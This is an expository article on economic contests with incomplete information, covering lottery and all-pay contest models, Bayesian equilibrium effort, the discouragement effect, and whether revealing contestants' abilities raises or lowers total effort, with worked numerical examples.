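# Contests with incomplete information about competitors' strength or position

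## The basic contest and what rivals may not know about each other

In economics, a contest is a competition in which players spend money, labour or time trying to win a prize and cannot recover it whether they win or lose. Examples include firms racing for a patent, lobbyists courting the same official, the two sides of a lawsuit, and states arming against each other. In most of these, players must also choose their effort without knowing how strong their rivals are or how much progress they have made. Economists call these contests with incomplete information, and mainly study whether this uncertainty leads rivals to spend more or less, and whether it leads them to take more care or cut corners.

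"Effort" here means anything a player spends to improve its chances of winning. "Ability" means a player's strength, which can come from a low cost of effort, a high value placed on winning, or a head start. Cost and value are interchangeable in most models, so a player whose effort costs half as much chooses the same effort as one that values the prize twice as highly.

### From effort to the chance of winning

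Every model of a contest needs a rule that turns efforts into chances of winning, the contest success function. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, set out the main forms. Write x for a player's own effort and y for its rival's. In an all-pay contest the highest effort wins for certain:

chance of winning = 1 if x > y, ½ if x = y, 0 if x < y

In a lottery contest a player's chance equals its share of total effort:

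chance of winning = x / (x + y)

The second rule works like a lottery. A player that buys 60 tickets against a rival's 40 wins with probability 60%, whereas under the all-pay rule the same player always wins. Both rules are cases of a more general formula, in which a player with effort x against a rival's effort y wins with probability x^µ / (x^µ + y^µ). The exponent µ measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At µ = 0 effort makes no difference and each player wins half the time. At µ = 1 the formula gives the lottery. The player with 60 against 40 wins 69% of the time at µ = 2 and about 88% at µ = 5, and as µ grows without limit the contest becomes all-pay.

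Simple stories about luck lead to these formulas, which can otherwise look arbitrary. *Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) retells an earlier one that suits research well. Each unit of effort gives a player one random draw from a common pool of ideas, and whoever draws the best idea wins. If one player has 60 draws and the other has 40, the first draws the best idea 60% of the time, exactly as in the lottery contest.

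*The All-pay Auction with Complete Information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1995) lists research races, political contests and job promotions among the uses of the all-pay auction. Two equal players in this auction cannot settle on fixed efforts, because whatever one spends, the other does better by spending either slightly more or nothing. In equilibrium both choose their efforts at random, and for a prize of 100 every effort from 0 to 100 is equally likely. In a lottery contest they can settle on fixed efforts, so it makes the better first example.

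### A lottery contest worked through

Take two players, a prize worth 100 to each, and effort that costs 1 per unit. Both know all of this, which makes it a contest with public information. A player that spends x against y expects

100 · x / (x + y) − x

One more unit of effort adds 100y / (x + y)² to the expected prize and costs 1. The player should stop where the two are equal, and solving for x gives the best response:

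x = √(100y) − y

A player's best response rises with its rival's spending until the two are equal, then falls. The best response is to spend 9 against a rival that spends 1, 21 against 9, and 25 against 25. It then drops to 21 against 49, 9 against 81, and nothing against 100.

Effort is worth most when the contest is close, and it is worth less at the two ends of the curve for different reasons. Against a rival whose effort is 1, an effort of 9 already wins 90% of the time, so more effort can improve the odds only a little. Against a rival whose effort is 81, an effort of 9 wins 10% of the time, and each further unit raises that chance by too little to be worth spending.

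In equilibrium, each player's effort is the best response to the other's. For two equal players, this happens only when each spends 25. Each then wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 50 − 25 = 25, and together they spend half the value of the prize. For n equal players, the formula in Wasser (2010), *Rent-seeking Contests under Symmetric and Asymmetric Information*, gives an effort of 100(n − 1)/n² each at this prize and cost. With ten players, each spends only 9, but total effort rises to 90.

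### Unequal players and the discouragement effect

Now let the rival's unit cost differ, and keep everything public.

| Rival's unit cost | Player's effort | Rival's effort | Total effort | Player's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (weaker rival) | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 67% |
| 1 (equal rival) | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.5 (stronger rival) | 22.2 | 44.4 | 66.7 | 33% |

Even when its own cost is unchanged, a player spends less against a weaker or stronger rival than against an equal one. This fall in effort when players learn that they are unequal is called the discouragement effect. The favourite, the player more likely to win, is on the rising side of the hump-shaped best-response curve, so it spends less when its rival spends less. The underdog is on the falling side, so it spends less when its rival spends more.

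Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, showed that a favourite able to commit effort in advance commits more than it would if both players chose at the same time, because this leads the underdog to reduce its effort. An underdog able to commit in advance commits less, which leads the favourite to reduce its effort too.

Many writers also claim that inequality lowers total effort, but the table casts doubt on that, since total effort rises when the rival gets stronger. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, examined the common models and found no robust foundation for the general claim. In one version, where a player's ability multiplies its effort, the textbook account holds exactly: equal players spend 25 each, and at a four-to-one advantage both drop to 16. But if the two unit costs move from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and 1.5, total effort stays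 at 50, split 37.5 to 12.5. If the values of the prize move from 100 and 100 to 150 and 50, total effort falls to 37.5. In a tournament model that Drugov and Ryvkin use as a counterexample, inequality raises total effort. Kirkegaard reaches a compatible conclusion for a wide family of contests that involve luck. When luck works the same way for both players, each works hardest at even odds, and both reduce their effort as the underdog weakens, but total effort follows no general rule. Discouragement is therefore a safe claim about one player's response, but not about total effort.

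Even the individual effect depends on the kind of contest. In lottery contests, extra effort by the side already exerting more always makes the other side's next unit of effort less effective. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, call this suppression and point out that it follows from the lottery formula. A patent race under strong patent protection plausibly works this way. Where discoveries leak and rivals can copy them, a leader's research may instead make the follower's research more productive, which Sorokin and Matros call empowerment. In their model, which allows both, private uncertainty about costs lowers effort under suppression and raises it under empowerment. Applying a result from the lottery model to a real race therefore requires an assumption about how knowledge spreads in that race.

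People also depart from the symmetrical pattern in the table. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* (March and Sahm, 2016) reports a lottery experiment in which subjects spent less against a stronger opponent than against an equal one, but did not spend less against a weaker one.

### When each player knows only its own ability

So far, both players have known each other's costs. Suppose instead that each player's unit cost is either 1 (strong) or 2 (weak), with equal probability, and that each knows only its own cost. Because a player doesn't know whether its rival is strong or weak, it can't respond to a single level of effort. It can only respond to what the rival would do if strong and what it would do if weak, taking into account how likely each is.

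A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of such plans, with one action for each ability, in which no player expects to gain by changing its own plan, given its beliefs about the others. Malueg and Yates (2004), in *Rent Seeking With Private Values*, solved a lottery-type contest with two possible abilities. With the costs above, the equilibrium plan is to spend about 23.6 if strong and 11.8 if weak. A strong player that spends 23.6 against a rival on this plan expects a net gain of 34.7, while spending 18 or 30 would bring it just under 34. The 23.6 is a compromise between the 25 it would spend against a rival it knew to be strong and the 22.2 it would spend against one it knew to be weak.

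A player's choice depends on what it believes about its rival's cost, on what it thinks the rival believes about the player's own cost, and so on without limit. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, ended this regress by assuming that a lottery assigns the costs before play begins. Every player knows the lottery's odds but sees only its own result, and beliefs about beliefs then follow from the shared odds.

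Wasser separates three cases by when the players choose their efforts. With no information, they choose before learning anyone's ability, including their own. With private information, they choose after each has learned only their own. With public information, also called complete information, they choose after learning everyone's ability. Cost enters the payoff in proportion to effort, so with no information only the average cost matters. Two players whose costs are equally likely to be 1 or 2 behave as if both costs were 1.5, and each chooses an effort of 16.7.

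### Four kinds of ignorance

In most of these models, contestants do not know a rival's ability, which stays fixed during the contest. A firm, for example, does not know whether a competing laboratory has better people or cheaper equipment.

A player may also not know its own ability, as Harsanyi allowed from the outset. For example, a laboratory trying a new technique has no record to judge its costs by. In the no-information case, players know neither their own ability nor their rival's, so if they behave differently when information is public, either kind of ignorance could be the reason.

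Two teams can know each other's strengths and still not know which of them is ahead. In a footnote, Harsanyi called information incomplete when players do not know the rules of the game, including the payoffs, and imperfect when they do not know the moves already made. Uncertainty about a rival's progress is mostly imperfect information. Progress changes during a race, and this uncertainty cannot arise in a contest where everyone chooses once and at the same time.

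Finally, players may not know how effort turns into success. In *Uncertain contest success function* (Grossmann, 2014), they face one of two contests without knowing which. One adds a fixed amount to every player's effort before the prize is decided, and the other subtracts the same amount. This adjustment changes how much players gain from effort. In the worked example, a known bonus of 5 to each side would cut effort from 25 to 20. Grossmann found that more uncertainty about the rule can raise effort, although an organiser that wanted the most effort would still do best to remove the uncertainty altogether.

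Real rivalries involve all four kinds of uncertainty, and each needs a different remedy. An inspector's count of a rival's missiles shows how far the rival has progressed but gives only limited evidence of how fast it could build more. Publishing a rival's budget doesn't help a firm find out whether its own approach will work.

A player can be uncertain about a rival and still hold beliefs that are right on average. If half of all such rivals are strong, a player that gives its rival a 50% chance of being strong holds a correct belief. It will often be surprised by a particular rival, but over many contests rivals will turn out to be strong about as often as it expects. A player that puts the chance at 80% holds a biased belief, and overconfidence is a bias of this sort about one's own ability. The standard equilibrium assumes correct beliefs, though Harsanyi extended the theory to players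 whose beliefs fit no common set of odds. A government that overrates a rival's arsenal once may have been biased, or may have made a sensible estimate that turned out wrong, and it takes a run of errors in one direction to tell which.

### Theory, laboratory, field and history

Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions and how much the results depend on them, but not which assumptions fit a given race. For example, uncertainty has opposite effects under suppression and empowerment. In the laboratory, an experimenter assigns abilities, decides who learns what and observes every choice, so the cause of a difference in effort is known. However, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, report that subjects in lottery contests regularly spend more than the equilibrium amount, which makes the direction of an effect more believable than its size.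 The stakes are also small compared with those of a firm or a state. Field data come from experienced players with real stakes, but Chowdhury and colleagues note that effort in wars, patent races and lobbying often goes unrecorded, and figures on costs and abilities are often proprietary. Economists therefore rely heavily on data from sport. History covers the largest races, and once archives open, researchers can sometimes compare what each side believed with what was true. But there are few cases, and researchers cannot rerun an arms race to see what would have happened if the two sides had known each other's numbers.

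## Equilibrium effort when each player knows only its own ability

Private information makes the all-pay contest easier to solve because each player can follow a fixed rule that sets its effort according to its ability. The rival can't predict that effort without knowing the ability, so players don't need to choose efforts at random, as two equal players must when abilities are public.

In what follows, ability is the value a player places on winning, and effort costs 1 per unit, unless stated otherwise.

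### Deriving the all-pay equilibrium

Suppose n players compete for a prize, and each player's value v for it is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. We look for a plan b(v) that every player follows and in which effort rises with value, so the player with the highest value always wins.

Take one player with value v and let all its rivals follow the plan. Choosing an effort then amounts to choosing which value z to imitate, at a cost of b(z). Imitating z beats any one rival with probability z, which is the chance that the rival's value lies below z, and beats all n − 1 of them with probability zⁿ⁻¹. The expected payoff is

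v · zⁿ⁻¹ − b(z)

Imitating a slightly higher value raises the expected prize at the rate (n − 1) · v · zⁿ⁻² and raises the cost at the rate b′(z). In equilibrium the player must do best by acting on its true value, so the two rates must be equal at z = v:

b′(v) = (n − 1) · vⁿ⁻¹

A player with value 0 has nothing to win and spends nothing. Adding up the slope from 0 to v gives

b(v) = ((n − 1)/n) · vⁿ

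Under this plan the payoff changes with z at the rate (n − 1) · zⁿ⁻² · (v − z), which is positive when z is below v and negative when z is above v. No other effort does better, so the plan is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

With two players, each chooses v²/2. That averages 1/6 per player, so total effort averages 1/3.

| Player's value | Effort with 2 players | With 3 players | With 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
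| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.005 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.341 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.9 |
| Average total effort | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.818 |

Players with low values make little effort because they rarely win and the prize is worth little to them when they do. In the two-player contest, a player with value 0.2 wins 20% of the time, so its expected prize is 0.04. A player with value 0.8 has an expected prize of 0.64. Each spends half its expected prize, so the player with four times the value makes sixteen times the effort. The contrast is sharper with more rivals. Against nine rivals instead of one, a player with value 0.8 wins only 13% of the time and cuts its effort by more than two thirds, while a player with value 1 nearly doubles its effort.

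*Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information* (Amann and Leininger, 1996) gives a version of the two-player formula that holds for any smooth distribution of values. A player's effort equals the average of all values below its own, multiplied by the chance that the rival's value is below its own. For a value of 0.8 in the example, that is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. In an ordinary auction where only the winner pays, the same player would bid the full 0.4. The all-pay rule scales the bid down by the chance of winning because losers pay too. Both auctions collect the same amount on average, which is the expected value of the lower of the two players' values, or 1/3 in the example.

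The formula also connects this equilibrium to the random one under public information. Let the chance that a value lies below v be v^m instead of v, so that a larger m bunches the values near 1. Total effort averages 0.33 at m = 1, 0.87 at m = 10 and 0.985 at m = 100. In the limit, each player's effort is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, as it is when both players know that both values are 1. Amann and Leininger conclude that the public-information result, in which players spend the whole value of the prize, is the limit of a contest in which they spend only part of it. On this reading, a player that seems to choose at random may be following a fixed plan based on a small difference in value that its rival can't see.

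### When each unit of effort costs more than the last

Under the plan above, strong players work far harder than weak ones, and the size of the gap depends on how the cost of effort grows. In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Moldovanu and Sela (2001) studied all-pay contests in which players differ in their private cost of effort and an organiser decides how to divide the prize money. In their model, an effort of x costs c · γ(x), where c is the player's private cost parameter and γ is a function that everyone knows.

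With a linear cost, γ(x) = x, the derivation is the same as before. With a nonlinear cost, we can treat γ(x), rather than effort x, as the player's choice. The contest is then the same as the linear one, so the same players win and each bears the same cost. Only effort changes, and we find it by applying the inverse of γ to the effort from the linear case. If γ(x) = x², for example, a player's effort is the square root of what it would have been with linear costs.

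Moldovanu and Sela work through a case with three players, a total prize of 1, and cost parameters equally likely to be anything from 0.5 (strongest) to 1 (weakest). Their formulas give these efforts:

| Cost parameter | Straight-line cost, one prize | Squared cost, one prize | Straight-line cost, two equal prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.24 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

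With linear costs, the strongest player exerts about 36 times the effort of the player at 0.9. With quadratic costs the ratio is 6, because the first units of effort cost every player little and the last ones cost even strong players a lot. So weak players nearly give up partly because the model assumes that each unit of effort costs a player the same. A laboratory that can add a few researchers cheaply, but finds each further expansion harder, is closer to the quadratic case.

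A second prize raises the effort of middling and weak players, who can realistically win it, and lowers the effort of the strongest, who gain less by coming first. When the cost of effort is linear, the loss outweighs the gain for any distribution of abilities, so an organiser that wants the most total effort should offer a single prize. When each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, several prizes can be better. In the example with squared costs, the best division is about 63% for first place and 37% for second.

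### Players who differ in their prospects

Rivals often know that they are unequal on average, even if neither knows the other's exact ability. For example, an established firm may usually value a patent more than an entrant does. Amann and Leininger solved the all-pay contest for two such players and proved that it has exactly one equilibrium.

The method matches each value v of one player with the value k(v) at which the other player would choose the same effort. The two players' highest types must choose the same effort, because if one chose more, it could cut back and still win for certain. Starting from that pair, the condition that no type gains by changing its effort determines the match for all lower types.

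In one of their examples, the favourite's value lies below v with probability v⁵ and the underdog's with probability v², so their average values are 0.83 and 0.67. The match is

k(v) = 0.375 + 0.625 · v⁴

Even when the favourite's value is close to 0, the matching underdog value stays above 0.375. The underdog therefore spends nothing when its value is below 0.375, which happens with probability 0.375², or about 14%. This result depends on how likely very low values are. If both players have a real chance of a value near zero, every type spends something.

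An underdog with a higher value can outspend a favourite with the same value. In the example, when both value the prize at 0.7, the underdog spends about 0.25 and the favourite about 0.08. The underdog knows that its rival is probably strong, so only high effort has much chance of winning, and a prize worth 0.7 justifies that effort. The favourite expects a weaker rival and can spend less. As a result, the prize sometimes goes to the player that values it less. For example, a favourite with value 0.8 spends as much as an underdog with value 0.63, so it loses to an underdog with value 0.7.

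### What happens when one of two equal players grows stronger

When both players' values are public, inequality between them reduces effort in an all-pay contest. With values v₁ > v₂, the stronger player's expected effort is v₂/2 and the weaker player's is v₂²/(2v₁). Raising v₁ therefore lowers the weaker player's expected effort and leaves the stronger player's unchanged.

Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, found that with private information, a small difference in strength raises effort rather than lowers it. Each player's value is drawn from a distribution between 0 and an upper limit, which measures the player's strength. The two distributions have the same shape but can have different limits. If the limits start out equal, a small rise in one of them increases both players' expected effort. Total effort rises by exactly half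 as much as it would if both limits had risen by the same amount.

In the table, the weaker player's number stays at 100 while the other player's rises. These numbers are the players' actual values under public information and the upper limits on their values under private information, where every value below the limit is equally likely.

| Stronger player | Public: stronger + weaker = total | Private: stronger + weaker = total |
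|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 + 50 = 100 | 16.7 + 16.7 = 33.3 |
| 110 | 50 + 45.5 = 95.5 | 18.0 + 16.9 = 34.9 |
| 150 | 50 + 33.3 = 83.3 | 22.5 + 17.1 = 39.6 |
| 200 | 50 + 25 = 75 | 26.7 + 16.7 = 43.3 |
| 1,000 | 50 + 5 = 55 | 43.3 + 7.6 = 50.9 |

Total effort can be compared within each column but not between them, because the average value under private information is only half the limit. Going down the table, total effort falls steadily in the public column, but in the private column it rises until the stronger player's limit is about 12.3 times the weaker's.

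The difference comes from how the weaker player responds. Under public information, if the weaker player kept spending as before, the stronger player would spend 100 and win for certain. In equilibrium, the weaker player must therefore spend low amounts more often. Under private information, the highest effort anyone chooses is well below 100. When the upper limit of the rival's possible values rises from 100 to 110, rivals with values above 100 would all want to match that old highest effort. A weaker player whose own value is close to 100 then gains by spending slightly more, which raises the highest effort. A weaker player with a low value may cut back instead, but when the two players' limits are close, the increases outweigh the cuts.

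Kirkegaard also separates two effects of one player growing stronger. Its absolute strength rises, which adds effort, and so does its strength relative to the rival. When the players are nearly equal and information is private, a small change in relative strength has almost no effect on total effort, so only the rise in absolute strength matters. For example, if the limits change from 100 and 100 to 110 and 90, total effort falls by about 1% when values are private and evenly spread. If known values change in the same way, it falls by 18%.

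The result holds however little private information there is, and Kirkegaard describes complete information as a knife-edge. That is correct for the direction of the effect of a small step away from equality, but it can mislead about the effect's size. As values bunch more tightly near their limits, total effort at any given gap approaches its level when values are public, so the range of gaps over which inequality raises effort shrinks towards zero. A large gap therefore still discourages effort among rivals who know each other well but not perfectly. The model also assumes that values can fall to zero, which Kirkegaard notes is of some importance.

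Suppose a contest organiser must admit a weak finalist and wants as much effort as possible. The best opponent is the one closest in strength if the players know each other's abilities, but a clearly stronger opponent may bring out more effort if each player knows only its own.

### Noisy signals about the rival

Rivals usually know something about each other from hiring, leaks or past performance. Chen (2021), in *All-pay auctions with private signals about opponents' values*, studied this in a two-player contest where each player's value for winning is either low or high. Each player sees its own value and a private signal of its rival's value, and the signal is right more often than not.

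Suppose first that there is no signal and each value is 1 or 3 with equal probability. Because many players now share the same ability, fixed efforts again can't be an equilibrium, and each type randomises over a range. A player with value 1 spends between 0 and 0.5, and a player with value 3 spends between 0.5 and 2. The ranges meet only at 0.5, so a high-value player always beats a low-value one. Total effort averages 1.5.

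Chen found that a weak signal preserves this order, and that the equilibrium is then the only symmetric one of its kind. When the signal is accurate enough, there is an equilibrium in which all types randomise over overlapping ranges of effort. A high-value player that believes its rival is weak has reason to exert less effort, so the prize sometimes goes to the player that values it less. Total effort in this model is also lower than it would be without any signal.

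### The lottery contest with two types

In an all-pay contest only the order of efforts matters. A player deciding whether to spend slightly more needs to know just one thing about its rival, which is how likely the rival's effort is to fall in the small gap it would overtake. In a lottery contest every level of rival effort affects the player's chance of winning. A player with value v that spends x, against a rival whose effort y is uncertain, should stop when

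v × the average of y/(x + y)² = 1

That average covers every effort the rival might choose. The rival's efforts depend on similar averages, so the condition for each type contains the efforts of all the others. With a continuous range of values, usually no formula solves all these conditions together. Gallice (2017), in *An approximate solution to rent seeking contests with private information*, notes that the problem quickly becomes intractable and offers an approximation.

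The two-type contest of Malueg and Yates is an exception, and their method is easy to follow with values of 1 and 3, each equally likely. Write L for the effort of a player with value 1 and H for that of a player with value 3. Half the time a player meets a rival of its own type. The stopping conditions are

for value 1: 1 × [ ½ · L/(2L)² + ½ · H/(L + H)² ] = 1

for value 3: 3 × [ ½ · H/(2H)² + ½ · L/(L + H)² ] = 1

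Multiply the first condition by L and the second by H:

L = 1 × [ 1/8 + ½ · LH/(L + H)² ]

H = 3 × [ 1/8 + ½ · LH/(L + H)² ]

The two brackets are now identical, so H = 3L. Substituting this into LH/(L + H)² gives 3/16, so the bracket equals 1/8 + 3/32 = 7/32. Each type therefore spends 7/32 of its value, which is 7/32 (about 0.22) for a player with value 1 and 21/32 (about 0.66) for a player with value 3.

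The brackets match only because players of both types meet their own type equally often. If 70% of players had the low value, low-value players would meet their own type 70% of the time and high-value players would meet theirs only 30% of the time, so efforts would no longer be proportional to values. Adding a third type also breaks the proportionality, because a player in the middle faces closer rivals on average than a player at either end.

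With the same two values, high-value players spend on average five times as much as low-value players in the all-pay contest without signals, and three times as much in the lottery. In the all-pay contest, a low-value player never beats a high-value one and has an expected net gain of zero. In the lottery, it wins a quarter of the time against a high-value player and has an expected net gain of about 0.16. Total effort averages 1.5 in the all-pay contest and 0.875 in the lottery. Weak players therefore come close to giving up mainly where a small lead decides the outcome, and they keep competing where luck gives them a real chance.

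Sui (2007), in *Rent-Seeking Contests with Private Values and Resale*, restates the general solution in a convenient form. Let s be the chance that the two players have the same value, and r the low value divided by the high one. Each player spends this fraction of its value:

s/4 + (1 − s) · r/(1 + r)²

If the players always share the same value, s = 1 and the fraction is 25%, as in a contest between players who know they are equal. With values of 1 and 3, it is 21.9% when the values are independent (s = ½) and 18.75% when the players always differ (s = 0). With values of 1 and 9, the independent case falls to 17%. Malueg and Yates conclude more generally that players spend less aggressively when lopsided match-ups become more likely, even though the two players have identical prospects beforehand. The discouragement effect therefore arises even when neither player knows who the underdog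 is.

### Whether there is an equilibrium, and only one

Without a formula for equilibrium effort, economists have to prove that the lottery contest has an equilibrium. They also want to know whether there is only one, because with several equilibria, a change in information could shift players from one to another and its effect would be ambiguous.

Hurley and Shogren (1998) showed that when one of two players has two possible values and the other has three, there is at most one equilibrium in which every type spends something. Fey (2008), in *Rent-seeking contests with incomplete information*, proved that a symmetric equilibrium exists for two players whose private costs are drawn uniformly from a range. Ryvkin (2010), in *Contests with private costs*, extended the analysis to any number of players and other continuous distributions of cost. Wasser proved that an equilibrium exists in a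 variant where every player starts with a small fixed amount of effort, and gave a condition under which it is unique.

*Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information* (Ewerhart and Quartieri, 2019) covers the widest range of cases. Players may have private information about their values, costs and budgets, and about how effectively their effort turns into success, as long as the number of possible situations is finite. An equilibrium exists if every player always has some budget, effort has constant or diminishing returns, and each further unit of effort costs at least as much as the last. Uniqueness requires a further condition on who knows what. Independent values satisfy this condition, as do many kinds of correlated values.

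The main obstacle to proving that an equilibrium exists is the jump in winning chances at zero effort. If nobody spends anything in a lottery contest, the usual rule gives each player an equal chance, but a player who alone spends any positive amount wins for certain. Suppose one player is known to have no budget. Its rival wants to spend as little as possible above zero, but there is no smallest positive amount, so it has no best choice and there is no equilibrium. Ewerhart and Quartieri first require a small minimum effort from every player with money, which guarantees an equilibrium, and then let the minimum shrink toward zero. When two players can both spend, the gain from outspending a rival becomes so large near zero that their efforts do not fall to zero with the minimum.

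These proofs allow comparisons but don't give the effort levels, which researchers still have to compute numerically in most cases. Someone applying the lottery model to a real rivalry will usually find clean algebraic results only in special cases, such as when there are two equally common types.

### Models in which a few numbers describe the rival

Another way forward is to change the contest success function so that a player needs to know less about its rival. Sorokin and Matros do this with a formula in which a player that spends x against y wins with probability

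½ + (x − y) · (c − b(x + y) + axy)

Here c sets how much the first unit of effort achieves, b sets how quickly returns diminish, and a is positive under suppression and negative under empowerment. For a prize of 1 and a unit cost of q, the best effort works out as

x = (c − q − a × average of y²) / (2b − 2a × average of y)

A player's choice of effort depends on only two facts about its rival, the average of the rival's effort and the average of its squared effort. Both are the same whatever the player's own cost, so the player's effort falls in a straight line as that cost rises. Under private information, this gives a single equilibrium that one can write down exactly. However, the model's formula can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1 when efforts are very unequal. The model has to cap these probabilities, and the simple solution applies only where the caps have no effect.

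Kirkegaard (2023), in *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests*, summarizes the rival with a single number. In this mixture model, each player's performance comes from either a good or a bad distribution. Effort raises the player's impact, which is the chance that the performance comes from the good distribution. In Kirkegaard's example, a firm that searches more for a subcontractor is more likely to find a good one, but even a good subcontractor sometimes delivers poor work.

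A rival may be uncertain about the player's value, costs and budget all at once. This uncertainty affects the rival only through the player's expected impact, which is the average chance that the player's performance comes from the good distribution.

With two players the result is stronger still. Let w be the chance that a good performance beats a bad one, p the player's impact and P the rival's expected impact. If both draw on the same two distributions, the player wins with probability

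½ + (w − ½) · (p − P)

If w is 80%, raising one's own impact by 10 percentage points adds 3 points to the chance of winning, whatever the rival does. The rival's strength affects the player's chance of winning but not the gain from extra effort. Each player therefore has one best effort regardless of its beliefs, and learning the rival's ability would not change that effort.

With three or more players, beliefs matter again. Suppose three players compete and a good performance almost always beats a bad one. If both rivals are sure to perform badly, performing well instead of badly raises a player's chance of winning from one third to nearly 1, a gain of two thirds. If both rivals are sure to perform well, the gain is only one third. Every type of player therefore puts in less effort as its rivals' expected impact rises. In the lottery contest, by contrast, a stronger rival can raise or lower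 effort, and in all-pay contests weak and strong types can respond in opposite directions.

If strong types become more common, players of each type exert less effort, but average performance rises because there are more strong players. Kirkegaard finds something similar when high values and large budgets go together more often. Players of each type spend less, but average performance improves because more players are both willing and able to compete hard.

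In all-pay contests with public information, an organiser can sometimes raise total effort by excluding the strongest player, which makes the contest more even. In a three-player mixture contest, the organiser can raise it only by excluding the weakest player, if at all. The two remaining players no longer respond to each other's strength, so matching them evenly would not increase total effort.

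All of this assumes that players know the distributions of good and bad performances in advance. If effort also changed the distribution of good performances, or if players were unsure of that distribution, expected impact would no longer be enough to describe a rival.

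## Whether revealing abilities raises or lowers total effort

The equilibria so far take the players' information as given, but somebody can often change it. For example, a funding agency can publish its list of applicants, and an industry association can circulate its members' figures. Telling players their own abilities moves a contest from no information to private information, and telling them their rivals' abilities as well moves it to public information. These two changes can have opposite effects on total effort.

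### The all-pay contest in three information cases

Take two players in an all-pay contest whose values for the prize are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

With no information, each player knows only that the prize is worth 1/2 to them on average. Both compete as if for a known prize of 1/2, and their total effort averages 1/2.

With private information, a player with value v spends v²/2, as derived earlier, and total effort averages 1/3.

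Let H be the higher value and L the lower. With public information, expected total effort is L/2 + L²/(2H). L averages 1/3, so the first term averages 1/6. For a given H, L is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to H, so L² averages H²/3 and the second term averages H/6. H averages 2/3, so the second term averages 1/9 overall, and expected total effort is 1/6 + 1/9 = 5/18.

| Information | Average value of the prize to its winner | Total effort | Players' combined net gain |
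|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Private | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Public | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.333 |

Players who don't know their own values are identical, so they compete until their total effort equals, on average, the average value of the prize. When each player knows their own value, total effort falls to the average of the lower of the two values, which cannot exceed the average value. This part of the ranking therefore holds for any distribution, as long as both players' values are drawn from it.

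In *Private versus complete information in auctions*, Morath and Münster (2008) found that players expect the same net gain whether information about their values is private or public, but that effort in all-pay auctions is lower when it is public. With public information, the player with the higher value expects to gain the difference between the two players' values, and the other expects to gain nothing. With private information, each player expects to gain the average of these amounts over the rival's possible values, so the average gain is the same in both cases.

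The difference in effort comes from who wins. With private information, the player with the higher value always wins. With public information, players choose their efforts at random, and in this example the player with the lower value wins a quarter of the time, so the prize is worth 1/18 less to its winner on average. Since the players' net gains don't change, their total effort must also fall by 1/18.

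### Firms that share information

Two firms in a research race could agree to show each other their figures. Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015), in *Information sharing in contests*, modelled this as an all-pay contest. They found that sharing lowers total effort if each firm's value for winning depends only on its own circumstances, as in the example above. But sharing raises total effort if winning is worth the same to both firms and each holds part of the evidence about that value.

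To see the second result, suppose that two firms each have a private estimate of the value of the market for a new drug. Each estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the true value is the average of the two. Without sharing, the equilibrium formula in Kovenock and colleagues gives a total effort of 1/3. With sharing, both firms know the true value and their combined spending equals it on average, so total effort averages 1/2. Effort rises because sharing removes the advantage that let each firm profit from its private estimate.

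If each firm decides on its own whether to share its information, it does better to keep it secret in both settings, whatever its rival does. When values are independent and the rival has revealed its own, a firm that hides its value can spend nothing if its value is lower than the rival's, and spend the rival's full value if it is higher. This guarantees it the gain it would get if both values were public, and in equilibrium it expects more.

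When values are independent, an agreement that binds both firms to share information doesn't change their expected profits, so they may sign it, which would lower total effort. When the value is common, they refuse to sign, although sharing would raise effort. If research effort also benefits outsiders, banning sharing in the independent case helps those outsiders without reducing the firms' expected profits. In the common-value case, requiring firms to share may be justified, but only if the added effort is worth more to society than it costs the firms.

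### How common strong players are

In a lottery contest, revealing rivals' abilities can raise or lower total effort, or leave its average unchanged, as in this example. Suppose two players each value the prize at 1 (weak) or 3 (strong), independently and with equal probability. If these values are private, total effort averages 0.875. If they are public, total effort is 1.5 for two strong players, 0.5 for two weak ones and 0.75 for a mixed pair, which also averages 0.875.

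Serena (2021), in *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types*, proved that this tie occurs only because the two types are equally common. If strong players are more common than weak ones, revealing everything produces more total effort than hiding everything. If they are rarer, hiding everything produces more. Serena also considered organisers who commit in advance to revealing only certain pairings. Solving the equilibrium conditions for values of 1 and 3 gives these totals:

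| What players learn about their rivals | 20% strong | 50% strong | 80% strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that both are strong, when they are | 0.640 | 0.897 | 1.227 |
| Everything | 0.620 | 0.875 | 1.220 |
| Nothing | 0.636 | 0.875 | 1.189 |
| Only that both are weak, when they are | 0.611 | 0.832 | 1.162 |

The switch happens because effort depends on what players believe about each other's beliefs. When only 20% of players are strong, a strong player usually meets a weak one. The weak player would spend 0.188 if it knew its opponent was strong, but when abilities are hidden it expects another weak player and spends 0.240. The strong player is the favourite, so it responds to this higher effort by raising its own. Its average effort is 0.630 when abilities are hidden and 0.600 when they are revealed.

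When 80% of players are strong, a weak player usually meets a strong one. That rival probably expects a strong opponent too, so it spends about 0.70, compared with the 0.56 it would spend if it knew its opponent was weak. The weak player is the underdog, so it responds to the strong player's higher effort by cutting its own to 0.181, less than it would spend if both abilities were public.

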